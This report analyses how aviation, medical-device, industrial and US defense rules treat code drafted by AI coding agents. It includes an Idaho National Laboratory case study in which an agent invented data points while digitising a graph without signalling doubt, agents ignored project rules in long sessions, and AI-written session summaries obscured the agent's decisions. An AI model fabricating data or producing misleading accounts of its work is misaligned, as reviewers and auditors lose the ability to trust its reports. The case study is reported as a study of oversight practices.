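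The timeout may still have been a good idea. EASA recommends that teams identify foreseeable sources of software error at the design stage, put the protection against each one into the requirements, and, at Levels A and B, consider runtime protection. The agent's timeout is a runtime protection, but it appeared in the code before anyone had specified it.

Zrelli and colleagues followed the intended order, correcting their requirements before turning to the design and the code. They checked the high-level requirements with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal description for counterexamples, and found a case in which the drone detected a threat but did not maneuver. They rewrote two requirements and added two derived ones, each with a written rationale. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then went through a checklist, which asked whether every derived requirement had a justification.

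AI can also reverse that order without anyone intending it. One valuable use of AI that Charrier lists is working out the intended function of existing code in order to write requirements for it. Given the finished rate limiter, an AI tool would probably write a clear requirement for the timeout. The trace from requirement to code to test would then be complete, and the timeout would look as if an engineer had specified it. A supplier that uses AI in this way should mark every requirement the tool produces as derived until someone finds a parent for it in the higher-level documents.

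### What EASA has said

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If an organization relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA proposes a risk-based filter for each area of aviation to decide which case applies.

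This is close to the logic of DO-178C, but the word "independently" could make it stricter. DO-178C requires no independence for verification at Level C, so a Level C team can let the author of the code review it. If the author drafted the code with a model, that review would satisfy DO-178C but would not be independent verification in EASA's sense. EASA also does not say in the paper whether two people who use the same model count as independent. It presents the paper as a contribution to international discussion, so an applicant can cite it to show the agency's thinking, but not as a means of compliance.

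The same paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. That passage is about systems in operation, but it applies equally to a reviewer who approves 40 lines of plausible C in two minutes.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its main AI document, the Concept Paper, on June 3, 2026. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and advanced automation with a remote human or no human, and asked for comments by August 12. The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the paper as 239 pages long, non-binding, and covering large language models. Both descriptions are about AI that takes part in aviation operations, and neither mentions AI that writes software on the ground.

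EASA seems to be handling tools separately. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show three strands of work for 2024 to 2027: Concept Paper Issue 03, a rulemaking task on trustworthy AI, and "AI-based tools". Guidance on coding assistants would be expected in the third strand, but an applicant should still search the full concept paper for anything on tools before its first meeting with the agency.

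### What the FAA has said

The FAA has published a general principle that covers AI-drafted code but, as far as the public record shows, no guidance specific to it. According to the 2024 roadmap, existing regulations and guidance were not written with AI-assisted development in mind but are general enough to apply to it. Companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". In practice, companies again have to use either the drafting-aid route or DO-330.

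The FAA's roadmap also lists better software development, testing and requirements traceability among its research priorities for AI. It suggests that language models trained on the industry's standards might do this work with more assurance than people, who also make mistakes, but notes that a model can invent material or fail to meet some criteria. The roadmap treats this as a research question and offers no certification credit for such tools.

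A draft policy statement, planned in the roadmap for release by the end of 2024, could have answered the question more directly. It was to ask applicants to disclose early if they plan to use AI in their systems "or in the development of documents". It is unclear whether source code would count as a document, and no issued version appears to be public. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) sets an interim policy for generative AI within the FAA and imposes no requirements on companies that apply for approval.

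An applicant can act on the disclosure idea before the policy is in place. Its certification plan can name the model and the tool around it, state that neither is qualified, list what they will produce, and identify the check that covers each kind of output. If AI will help with reviews or tests, the plan should state that too, since those uses are more likely to need qualification. EASA's paper also encourages early technical exchanges that bind neither side. A disagreement about credit is much easier to settle then than after the supplier has skipped the reviews.

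The supplier also has to keep the plan up to date. When an applicant modifies approved software, EASA guidance calls for an analysis of the change's impact that considers, among other things, new tool versions and new uses of a tool. A new model behind the same product name is in effect a new tool version, so it needs the same analysis.

### Learned models inside the aircraft

ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, is a standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning, such as a camera system that recognizes runways. It does not settle how to certify model-written code, though people sometimes expect it to. The Air Current describes the first version as limited to frozen models trained on labeled examples.

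In such a system, the neural network itself runs on the aircraft. Nobody can trace its weights line by line to requirements, so the standard has to rely on other evidence, such as the quality of the training data. The rate limiter puts no network on the aircraft, only 40 lines of C that a reviewer can read, trace and test. The flight computer runs them the same way even though a network on the ground drafted 30 of them. The supplier could comply with all of ED-324 without showing that the rate limiter is correct. If a language model wrote the C code that loads and runs a runway-recognition network, the system would have both an onboard network and model-written code, and that C code would still come under DO-178C.

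The standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE and the European body EUROCAE has been working on it since 2019. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, once gave a target of December 31, 2025. EUROCAE opened the draft for public comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that month to expect publication in June 2026. By June 2026, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* gave the expected date as the end of that year. Neither further delay nor the wait for the standard's supporting information, which EUROCAE plans for June 2027, would hold up a supplier with model-written C.

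The same ELISA slides point to ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It is not an aviation standard, so an avionics applicant who wanted to use it in place of DO-330 would have to persuade the authority to accept it as an alternative means of compliance.

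## Approving medical devices and industrial control software

Medical device makers have no equivalent of DO-330, the avionics standard for qualifying tools. IEC 62304 requires them to plan and control their development tools, but it does not rank tools by the harm their errors could cause, so most of the protection comes from checks on the code itself. IEC 61508, the industrial control standard, does rank tools, and a coding assistant that writes product code belongs in its strictest class.

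### What class C requires

If the invented rate limiter drove the plunger of an infusion pump instead of part of an aircraft, moving the plunger too fast could deliver a fatal overdose. Its 40 lines of code would therefore be class C unless something outside the software, such as a mechanical governor, reliably prevented the harm.

Class B and class C software share most of their obligations, including an architecture, verification of each software unit, integration tests and a risk analysis that treats software faults as possible causes of injury. Class C adds:

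- a development plan that names the standards, methods and tools for the class C parts
- a detailed design for every unit and interface, and a check that it fits the architecture
- evidence that any separation between software items that the risk controls depend on actually works
- further acceptance criteria for each unit, which cover such things as the order of events, fault handling, initialization of variables, memory use and boundary conditions.

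Under the criterion on initialization, a reviewer would look at the 10 lines the engineer rewrote, which handle the first cycle after power-up. The detailed design is harder to get right with an agent, because the agent can go straight from a requirement to working C and write the design document afterwards from its own code.

Unlike DO-178C, IEC 62304 doesn't require a specific level of test coverage or a tester other than the code's author. An engineer could have an agent write the plunger function and its tests, review both alone, and still comply.

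The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to close part of this gap by requiring every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The Quality Management System Regulation, which replaced most of the old quality regulation on February 2, 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485. That standard requires design reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but none of them has to be independent. A company that uses agents has good reason to keep requiring an independent reviewer in its own procedures.

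IEC 62304 also requires makers of class B and C software to control any tool or setting that could affect the product. Its examples are compilers and build files. A coding agent, its model version and its instruction files also fit this description.

### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for two kinds of software. One is off-the-shelf software that already exists, is generally available and was not developed for the medical device. The other is previously developed software without adequate records of how its developers made it. A device maker that uses SOUP in class B or C software has to:

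- state what the item must do and what hardware and software it needs
- identify it by title, manufacturer and version
- consider its failure as a possible cause of harm
- check published lists of its known bugs.

The maker generally doesn't have to produce a detailed design for the item or verify its individual units.

There is a reasonable case for classing model-written code as software of unknown provenance (SOUP). Nobody can reconstruct why the model wrote a given line, and the line may closely follow public code from its training data. The SOUP rules also assume that the item may fail in unexpected ways, which is sensible for an agent's draft. If a squash merge and a lost session log have left no trace of the drafting, it seems odd to call the code's provenance known.

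The argument against classifying the plunger function as SOUP is that it does not meet the definition. The function did not exist before the engineer asked for it, and the agent wrote it for this device. It has no manufacturer, version number or public bug list, so half of the SOUP duties would not apply. Classifying it as SOUP would also weaken the checks, because the maker could then skip the detailed design and unit verification that class C requires of new code.

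The second argument is stronger for new code. "Provenance" in SOUP refers to records of the development process, and IEC 62304 has never counted the author's identity among them. If the maker has the requirement, the design, the reviews and the test results, losing the attribution record doesn't turn the function into SOUP. If a company buys an old codebase, any agent-written functions in it that lack design or test records do fit the definition, as human-written ones would. A library that an agent downloads and adds to the project is also SOUP, and is easy to miss if nobody reads the list of changed files.

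### The FDA submission

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 29, 2023 to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. An application to sell one must include a plan for handling vulnerabilities after release, evidence of secure development processes, and an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

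FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers more devices than the statute, including those with no network connection. It is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. The file it describes contains a threat model, a cybersecurity risk assessment, information on third-party components, an assessment of unresolved bugs, security architecture diagrams, test results, labeling and a plan for the years after release. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the February revision mainly aligned the text with the new quality regulation.

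The amount of documentation depends on the cybersecurity risk, which can differ from the safety risk. In FDA's example, a simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls, but the same thermometer in a safety-critical control loop needs much more design work and evidence. By that logic, a networked infusion pump with the plunger function would need extensive documentation, whether a person or an AI wrote the function.

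The SBOM in that file, like the aircraft supplier's, would not mention the function, because the function is the maker's own code. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that in the 2023 version of the guidance FDA encouraged the usual industry formats and expected a justification if a maker could not supply the information. That expectation concerns missing data about components, so it gives makers no reason to explain a missing attribution record.

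FDA's rules on development tools are looser than those in avionics. Through ISO 13485, they require a manufacturer to validate the software used in its quality system before first use and after changes, with effort that matches the risk. For production and quality software, FDA's guidance on "computer software assurance", final since September 2025, recommends doing this by deciding what the software is for, working out whether its failure could endanger patients, and testing accordingly. The guidance was written with factory systems and quality databases in mind and does not explain how to assure a tool that writes device code.

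In a 2002 text, since superseded, the FDA accepted that a device maker could not exhaustively test a compiler. The maker could instead rely on independent certification or the vendor's bug list. A language model has no such certification, and no bug list could cover what it might write, so a maker would have to rely on checks of the model's output.

### Whether the maker must disclose it

No published FDA rule appears to require a submission to disclose that a model wrote some of the device's code. Section 524B does not, and the 2026 cybersecurity guidance mentions AI in connection with devices that contain it. Reviewers also have few chances to notice, since submissions do not normally include source code. FDA's 2023 guidance on device software lets a maker declare conformity with IEC 62304 instead of describing its development process, and the tool list then stays in the company's files.

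An FDA inspector can still ask for those files. Under IEC 62304, the development plan for class C software has to name the tools, so leaving out a coding agent the team uses every day is a finding even though no rule on AI exists. If FDA asks how the company wrote the code, a false answer is a much more serious problem than the code's origin. A maker that wants to avoid surprises can volunteer the details an avionics applicant would put in a certification plan, but this may prompt questions that competitors who stay silent will not get.

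### Tool classes in industrial control

IEC 61508 classifies "off-line support tools", which help to develop the software but cannot directly influence the system while it runs. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group that publishes checklists for assessors, gives the definitions:

| Class | What the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Text editor, configuration control tool |
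| T2 | Supports tests or verification, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one in the product | Static analyzer, coverage tool |
| T3 | Produces output that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Optimizing compiler |

A coding assistant that suggests C for the product is T3 because its output contributes to the program, even if a person accepts every line. The definition leaves little room to classify it as T1 on the grounds that it runs inside a text editor, since the T1 examples include design tools only if they have no automatic code generation. The same assistant is T2 when it only writes tests or reviews code, so a supplier should classify each use separately.

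Requirements tools are hard to classify. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from the certification company UL Solutions, criticizes the current edition of the standard for treating them as T1, with no qualification and no analysis of what their errors could do. Although the standard's examples suggest T1, the words "directly or indirectly" support putting a model that drafts requirements in T3, which is the cautious choice.

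For T2 and T3 tools, the 61508 Association's assessors look for documentation that clearly defines the tool's behavior and an assessment of how the tool could fail. T3 tools also need evidence that they conform to their specification or documentation. This evidence is difficult to provide for a language model, for the same reason as under DO-330. A long record of successful use is hard to claim for a model that the vendor replaces every few months, and EL-Sayed notes that each new version of a tool needs qualification.

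Under IEC 61508, a supplier without evidence of a tool's conformity can instead use effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults would cause. The assessors' checklist includes restricting which of the tool's functions engineers may use, checking its outputs, and using a different tool for the same purpose. In practice, this matches the avionics approach of treating the tool as a drafting aid.

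Code already in the product with its records missing comes under the rules for pre-existing software. A supplier can show that the original developers followed IEC 61508, show that the code has a good record in use, or assess it after the fact. The last option is the realistic one for agent-written functions with no history. It requires a full specification, systematic reviews and tests of all parts of the code, and evidence that unneeded functions cannot interfere with safety. The 61508 Association's guide also states that a supplier with no evidence for an element cannot use it in a safety-related system.

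### The draft third edition

The next edition of IEC 61508 will replace these classes with a calculation. EL-Sayed's slides show how an earlier draft worked. The supplier first decides whether the tool can introduce errors, can only miss them, or has a negligible effect compared with human mistakes. It then takes the safety impact, from 1 to 4, and asks where it would notice a mistake by the tool. The answers give a minimum confidence level. For a tool that can introduce errors, such as a coding assistant, the levels are:

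| Safety impact | Errors caught in the tool's own output | Errors caught in something made from that output | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the 40 lines control an industrial valve with a safety impact of 3. If reviewers and a static analyzer examine the C code, the assistant needs level 1, for which the draft highly recommends a usage plan and user documentation. A vendor and a supplier could produce both. If the team only tests the compiled program, the level is probably 2, because the program is made from the tool's output. If nobody checks the output, the level is 3, and the draft highly recommends evidence of the tool's specification and verification, which a supplier cannot provide in any useful form for a language model.

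IEC's draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) keeps the scheme in outline and has a mandatory annex on confidence in tools. The draft's only rules on AI are references to outside guidance. IEC registered the text for the final approval stage on June 1, 2026, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition and its three classes apply.

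The car industry's ISO 26262 already uses a similar idea. A team rates whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely that error is to be prevented or detected, and these ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL) from 1 to 3. A coding assistant can affect safety, so its level depends on the second rating. It can be TCL1, which needs no qualification, if its output is thoroughly reviewed and tested, but it is TCL3 with little or no checking. For TCL3 tools at the strictest safety level, ASIL D, 2013 slides from the testing company TÜV SÜD highly recommend validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard. A history of successful use carries less weight at that level.

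### Guidance on AI as a development tool

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but doesn't set requirements. Its scope covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect against an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps design and develop safety functions. Coding assistants fall only under the last of these.

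Most of TR 5469 is about learned functions that run in the product. Among the problems of verifying them, it lists the lack of a specification written in advance. A rate limiter does not have that problem, because its requirement exists before any code does. TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into classes according to how far existing safety standards can handle it. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, objected that the classes in the 2022 draft ignored the particular features of each technology. It also objected that the draft's way of grading AI uses took no account of the risk from the system as a whole. Whether or not those objections are right, the classes are of little help for model-written C, which is ordinary code once it is in the product.

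The planned successor, TS 22440, should deal with coding tools more directly, because its draft has the appendix on AI tools that Charrier pointed out. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the technical specification, which has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says its scope includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions".

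TS 22440 is still a draft. ISO and IEC began with a single document, deleted that project on May 6, 2024, and replaced it with a three-part series. The most recent recorded milestone was on April 11, 2026, when the comment period for the committee draft of the examples closed, according to ISO/IEC. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 that BSI published for comment covers some kinds of AI only in combination with TS 22440, and the new edition could come out before TS 22440 does. A supplier can use the draft appendix to prepare its arguments, but an assessor does not have to accept it.

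### Security of the development process

IEC 62443-4-1 covers a different risk, deliberate attacks on the controller. It sets out eight practices for developing industrial control products securely: managing security, specifying security requirements, designing securely, implementing securely, testing, handling reported flaws, delivering updates and writing guidelines for users. The FDA names the US version as one framework that medical device makers may use, so the same process can serve both a valve controller and an infusion pump.

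Three of the standard's requirements affect coding agents. The maker must protect its development environment, which includes any agent that can edit files and run commands there. The maker must also review code for security weaknesses and follow a secure coding standard, no matter who or what wrote the code. Finally, it must manage the security risk of external components, which include a library that an agent installs but not a function that the agent writes. The standard does not require makers to label model-written code.

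### The Idaho National Laboratory case

Unlike these documents, *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, May 2026) describes a real project that used coding agents under a strict quality regime. The work took place at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research center.

The software, TMAP8, is an open-source program that predicts how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion energy systems. It does not control any equipment, but an error in it could affect safety indirectly by making engineers underestimate how much tritium a wall holds or leaks. The laboratory develops it under NQA-1, the nuclear quality standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, although fusion tools don't have to meet that standard. NQA-1 contains about 150 requirements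 for software, which apply more strictly where safety depends on the result.

The team wrote its rules for agents into an AGENTS.md file in the repository and matched each practice to a clause of NQA-1. The standard's subpart on software is SP 2.7.

| Practice | NQA-1 clause |
|---|---|
| Each commit states how much AI took part, and in what way | SP 2.7-203.2(c) |
| Each commit links to an issue that explains its purpose and design | SP 2.7-401 |
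| Session logs are in version control | SP 2.7-402.1, 404.3 |
| An independent human reviews every change | SP 2.7-402.1 |
| AGENTS.md is under version control | SP 2.7-500 |
| Hooks check the record before each commit | SP 2.7-203, 500 |
| Every change runs the full set of verification and validation tests | SP 2.7-404, 404.4 |
| The project rejects changes that fail the tests or lack a record | SP 2.7-202 |
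| The human developer is the author and is fully accountable | Part I, R3-401 |

The team did the matching itself, and the paper includes no outside auditor's opinion of it. The matching is still useful to other suppliers because it ties an AI rule, such as disclosure in commits, to a documentation duty that predates coding agents.

The team then used agents to add two validation cases to TMAP8, which has more than 38 verification and validation cases. A validation case compares the program's predictions with a published experiment. The team considered such cases a good way to test agents because a known answer should expose a mistake, whether a person or an agent made it.

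#### A published model to copy

The first case used an experiment on tritium escaping from a lithium ceramic after neutron irradiation. The experimenters had already published equations that fit their data, so the task was to reproduce them in TMAP8. A developer gave the paper to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and asked it what the experiment had measured, which physical mechanisms could explain the results, how TMAP8 could represent those mechanisms, and what plan it would propose. As AGENTS.md required, the agent asked for an issue number before it started.

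The agent extracted the equations, wrote the input files, tests and documentation, and then helped tune the model's parameters. Tuning cut the error against the measurements from 23.1% to 9.2%.

But the agent had left out a term. When the ceramic heats up, the radiation damage heals and releases the tritium trapped in it, and one equation in the published paper was ambiguous about this. The agent copied the ambiguity, so the program overestimated the trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing found the omission, which automated checks alone had missed. The agent also proposed writing a new C++ class for a job that a few lines in an input file could do.

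This weakens the argument for relying on validation cases to catch errors. The team tuned the parameters against the same measurements it used to judge the model, and a model with a missing term can often be tuned to look acceptable. The improvement from 23.1% to 9.2% is therefore stronger evidence of a good fit than of correct equations. A second experiment that was not used for tuning would be a better check.

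#### No model to copy

The second case used an experiment on deuterium, a form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten under thin layers of oxide. As far as the team knew, nobody had published a model of these results, so the agent, OpenAI's Codex with a model the paper calls ChatGPT 5.4, had to propose one. It offered two ways to represent the physics and recommended treating the oxide as a separate region with a boundary. The developer found this needlessly complicated and replaced it with a continuous description. After about 70 commits, some by people alone, the physics model reproduced the main trends but still differed from the data in the shape and height of some peaks.

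The worst error came before any modeling, when the developer asked the agent to convert experimental results, available only as a graph, to numbers. The agent captured some of the complex trends but ignored some points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. Someone had to redo the work by hand.

A validation test can catch a wrong equation, but it is unreliable if its reference data is invented. An industrial supplier runs the same risk if an agent reads a valve's speed limit off a data sheet and uses that number in both the code and the expected test result, because the test could pass even if the agent misread the number. People should enter or check reference values themselves, even if an agent writes everything else.

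#### Long sessions and time saved

In both cases, the agents drifted toward overcomplicated solutions and simplified them only when a developer told them to. In long sessions, they also broke rules in AGENTS.md because the model was no longer effectively attending to those instructions. The team concluded that automatic checks should enforce a project's essential rules. For example, a hook can copy the session log into the commit even if the agent doesn't.

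With an agent, a developer who knew little about the particular physics finished a validation case in about six hours. A comparable case had taken an experienced contributor four to five days. Bhave and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, and they found that the burden of review grows with the amount of material an agent produces. The comparison also does not show how much time reviewers spent.

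#### Why no agent counts as the reviewer

NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify software, and the laboratory's quality plan requires that person to be an independent human. The team made no exceptions. An agent may criticize a change before review, but its approval does not satisfy the requirement, even if its only job is to find faults.

The missing term explains why. The agent reproduced the gap in the paper, and a second agent working from the same paper could easily do the same. The human reviewer could reason from physics that the paper left unclear. This is only one example, and a strong model might well have spotted the gap if asked to check the physics. But the rule also exists because an agent cannot be held accountable for a bad approval, and better models will not change that.

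A second rule makes the person who directs the agent the author of the whole change, no matter how much of it the agent wrote. Like the FAA's principle of treating AI as a tool, this rule stops engineers from acting as independent reviewers of their own agents' work.

#### Summaries that left out decisions

The team kept the complete session logs in a machine-readable format and had AI write summaries of them for people to read. Bhave and colleagues report that the summaries notably shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. An auditor who read only the summary of a session might never learn that the agent had tried and dropped another approach.

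They suggest adding instructions to AGENTS.md to preserve important decisions and prompts. That may help, but the same paper reports that agents overlook instructions in that file, so the full log has to remain the record, with the summary only as a guide to it. They also suggest keeping simplified versions of older logs to save space. For the same reason, that suits research code better than an industrial controller, whose failure someone may have to investigate after 20 years. Lossless compression would save much of the space without the risk of losing evidence.

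They also see little value in treating the model as a controlled item, because the same version can produce different output from the same input. They do think recording which version contributed to a commit could be useful. IEC 61508 is stricter and requires the project's records to include the version of any T3 tool.

### What each regime requires

| Regime | Tools | Origin of the code | Independent review |
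|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, class C | Plan names the tools; maker controls those that could affect the product | Maker lists SOUP; no record of human or model authorship | No requirement |
| FDA | Maker validates quality system software in proportion to risk | SBOM of outside components for cyber devices; no duty to disclose model-written code | Design reviews include specialists, who need not be independent |
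| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Classes T1 to T3; a coding assistant that writes product code is T3 | Records give the tool's version and the items it generated | Assessor is an independent person at SIL 1, department at SIL 2 and organization at SIL 3 and 4 |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 to TCL3; qualification above TCL1 | No record of human or model authorship | Independence rises with the safety level |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Maker secures the development environment | Maker manages the risk of outside components | Testers are independent of developers for important security tests |
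| NQA-1, as applied at Idaho | Team sees little value in controlling the model, but some in recording its version | Each commit discloses AI involvement; session logs are in the repository | A human other than the author; no agent counts |

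## Following the US defense department's rules on AI-assisted development

The US military now has rules specifically for model-written code, while the rules civil regulators apply to such code were mostly written with other software in mind. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the Department of War's instruction on how it develops, buys and runs software, covers AI-assisted development in section 3.6. That section encourages the use of AI and requires projects to record which models they used, but it does not require anyone to mark code as model-written.

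The document is officially DoW Instruction 8430.01 because the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the "Department of War", though many people will look for it as a DoD instruction. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on August 31, 2026, and it took effect on September 8. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) covers the same text, as the title, signatory, dates, 37-page length and quotations all match. The article leaves out two points that matter to an auditor. Approved AI tools must allow audits of their use, and parts of the department can ask for exceptions to the whole instruction.

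### Who and what it covers

The instruction binds the department's own organizations, such as the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies. It applies to all their software regardless of cost, including software in highly classified programs.

It covers weapon systems, though it never mentions them by name. Its procedures extend to embedded systems, and it applies to national security systems, which US law defines to include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The invented rate limiter would be in scope if it moved the fins of a missile.

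Research and prototype software is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A supplier could therefore use an agent to draft the rate limiter for a prototype without having to record which model it used. That duty would begin when the missile went into production, and by then someone might have deleted the branch and the session log. A supplier that hopes for a production contract should keep records from the first prototype.

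The instruction applies to contractors only through their contracts. Its definition of "covered software" includes anything developed on the department's behalf, and it requires the department's organizations to pass some duties on to contractors, such as reporting serious vulnerabilities. Section 3.6 has no such requirement, so a supplier has to check whether its own contract includes the AI rules. An auditor should ask whether the program has an exception before treating a missing record as a violation.

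### Section 3.6, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) makes developers and their teams fully accountable for code they generate or change with AI. It treats such code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions. The reviewer does not have to be independent, so the engineer who prompted the agent could read the rate limiter and approve it alone. DO-178C at Level A and the Idaho laboratory's rules are both stricter. A team that has lost track of which changes came from a model can't tell where this rule applies, but it can avoid this problem by having a person review every change to a critical function.

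Paragraph (b) protects government data by allowing non-public department information, including code and design documents, into a generative AI service only if the service runs on the department's information systems and its personnel have approval to use it. Read literally, this excludes public chatbots and also an open model that a supplier runs on its own disconnected computers, which keeps the data safe but is not on the department's systems. The department may still accept such a setup, because the paragraph also cites a separate instruction on contractors' systems that handle department information. The supplier should get the department's answer in writing.

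One approved service is GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI, which it planned to open to contractors as well as staff. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three models are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT launched with chat and file features, mainly for planning, logistics and administration. An engineer who asks it for a C function and pastes in the answer may be following paragraph (b) exactly, yet the supplier's repository will contain no trace of the model. The portal may have logs, but the supplier would have to ask the government for them.

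Under paragraph (c), AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, goes through the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code. Before merging it, someone has to check explicitly for security flaws, effects on safety, logic errors, "subtle bugs", copied intellectual property and license obligations. The paragraph does not require tests to come from a person or model that has not seen the code, so the misreading of "cycle" could still end up in both the rate limiter and its test.

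Paragraph (d) limits the department to AI tools that have passed its cybersecurity approval. The vendor must guarantee by contract that it will not use government data or prompts to train outside models, and designated officials must be able to monitor how people use the tool.

Approval can also end suddenly. Early in 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems, after the company insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late August, Vincent reports, a federal judge called the department's actions "illegal and baseless". The order covered the products but not code they had already written. If it had, a program without attribution records would have had no reliable way to find that code.

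Paragraph (e) requires benchmarks, monitoring and bias checks for each "AI-enabled capability". It seems aimed at AI that runs inside a finished system, and it is unclear whether it also covers coding agents. Paragraph (g) requires training on common flaws in AI-generated code, prompting for secure code, and license risks. Paragraph (h) encourages the department to use AI to automate software development.

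### The record of models

Only paragraph (f) deals with origin. It requires software projects to record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" and to include that record in the package of evidence that accompanies the software, much like an SBOM. The wording also covers a coding assistant that helped write ordinary C and a model that only wrote tests, although the paragraph's title, "AI Component Transparency", suggests a rule about learned components.

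| Detail | Required by (f)? | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Yes | Finding the projects that used a faulty model |
| Significant datasets | Yes | Checking whether a poisoned dataset was involved |
| Dates of use | No | Narrowing the search to code changed in that period |
| Whether the model wrote code, tests or both | No | Finding tests that may share the code's mistakes |
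| Commits or lines | No | Finding the code itself |
| Prompt | No | Seeing what the engineer asked for |

The instruction does not define "AI-generated" either, so it gives no answer on the engineer's 10 rewritten lines.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers find that one model version tends to introduce a particular flaw. A manufacturer with 50 products could use the required records to identify the six whose developers used that version. For the 200,000-line system, the minimum record would show only that the model had written some of the code. If the supplier had also recorded that its engineers used that version from February to May, it could limit the search to the 18,000 lines changed in those months. A line-level record might narrow the search to 2,600 lines. The required records help a manufacturer choose which products to investigate, but the supplier needs its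 own attribution record to find the code.

### What a supplier has to deliver

Section 3.5 applies whether a person or a model wrote the software. Everything that runs on the department's networks needs machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build and its security. The chief information officer sets the formats on a department website. In practice, a supplier can expect to be asked for:

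- an SBOM that includes open-source and commercial components and their indirect dependencies, and identifies any gaps
- a record of the build from a secure, automated process
- results of security tests and analysis
- prompt reports of critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities, as a condition of continued use.

In the instruction, "provenance" means a verifiable history of the software's origin and build process, and "pedigree" means a cryptographic chain of custody. These terms can mislead someone looking for authorship, because a signed build attestation of the kind SLSA describes could supply much of both without recording any use of an AI model. This "pedigree" also differs from the CycloneDX field and the draft authorship format of the same name, so a contract that uses the word should define it.

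Before choosing a third-party component, the department's organizations have to consider its support, source, and dependencies, the developer's security practices, protection against tampering, and foreign influence. For open-source projects, they also have to examine who controls the project and how carefully it reviews contributions. The list does not include whether a project accepts AI-generated code. A supplier choosing a motor driver library could check this when examining how the project reviews contributions, since few popular projects have a written AI policy.

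The 2026 instruction goes further than the Army's earlier rules. The Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) adopted SBOMs to reduce supply chain risk. ExecutiveGov reported that the policy left out cloud services and that the Army expected to have contract language ready by February 2025. According to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024), the Army favored SBOMs over attestations, in which vendors certify their own security practices. The 2026 instruction covers cloud services and requires both SBOMs and attestations, although its attestations concern custody of the software.

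Other programs aim to speed up approval. According to the security vendor Finite State (2025), the Software Fast Track that the department announced would require vendors to provide SBOMs for both the product and its production environment, and an independent third party would certify them. In the Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, companies stressed that they wanted to generate such evidence automatically and in standard formats.

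On October 23, 2026, the Army started Project Gatekeeper to speed up the accreditation of vendors' software. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the Army will soon use frontier AI models in its security testing. The record under paragraph (f) would let the Army avoid testing a product with the same model that wrote it.

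A US law on AI security does not fill the gap on authorship. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense policy law calls for a security framework for AI that the defense department acquires, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Contractors that develop or host such AI would have to follow it. A supplier that uses a commercial agent to write ordinary C does not appear to be covered. The law also relies on CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors. The chief information officer suspended the move to CMMC's second phase in July, according to a Department of War (2026) contracting memo, but suppliers still have to meet the baseline security rules for sensitive data.

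### The canceled call for coding tools

Six months before the instruction, the department tried to buy coding tools that could have produced better records. On February 19, 2026, its Chief Digital and AI Office and the Army published a call for commercial products, which MeriTalk reports covered both coding assistants and coding agents. The department had no standard coding tools for all its developers and saw this as a disadvantage compared with private companies.

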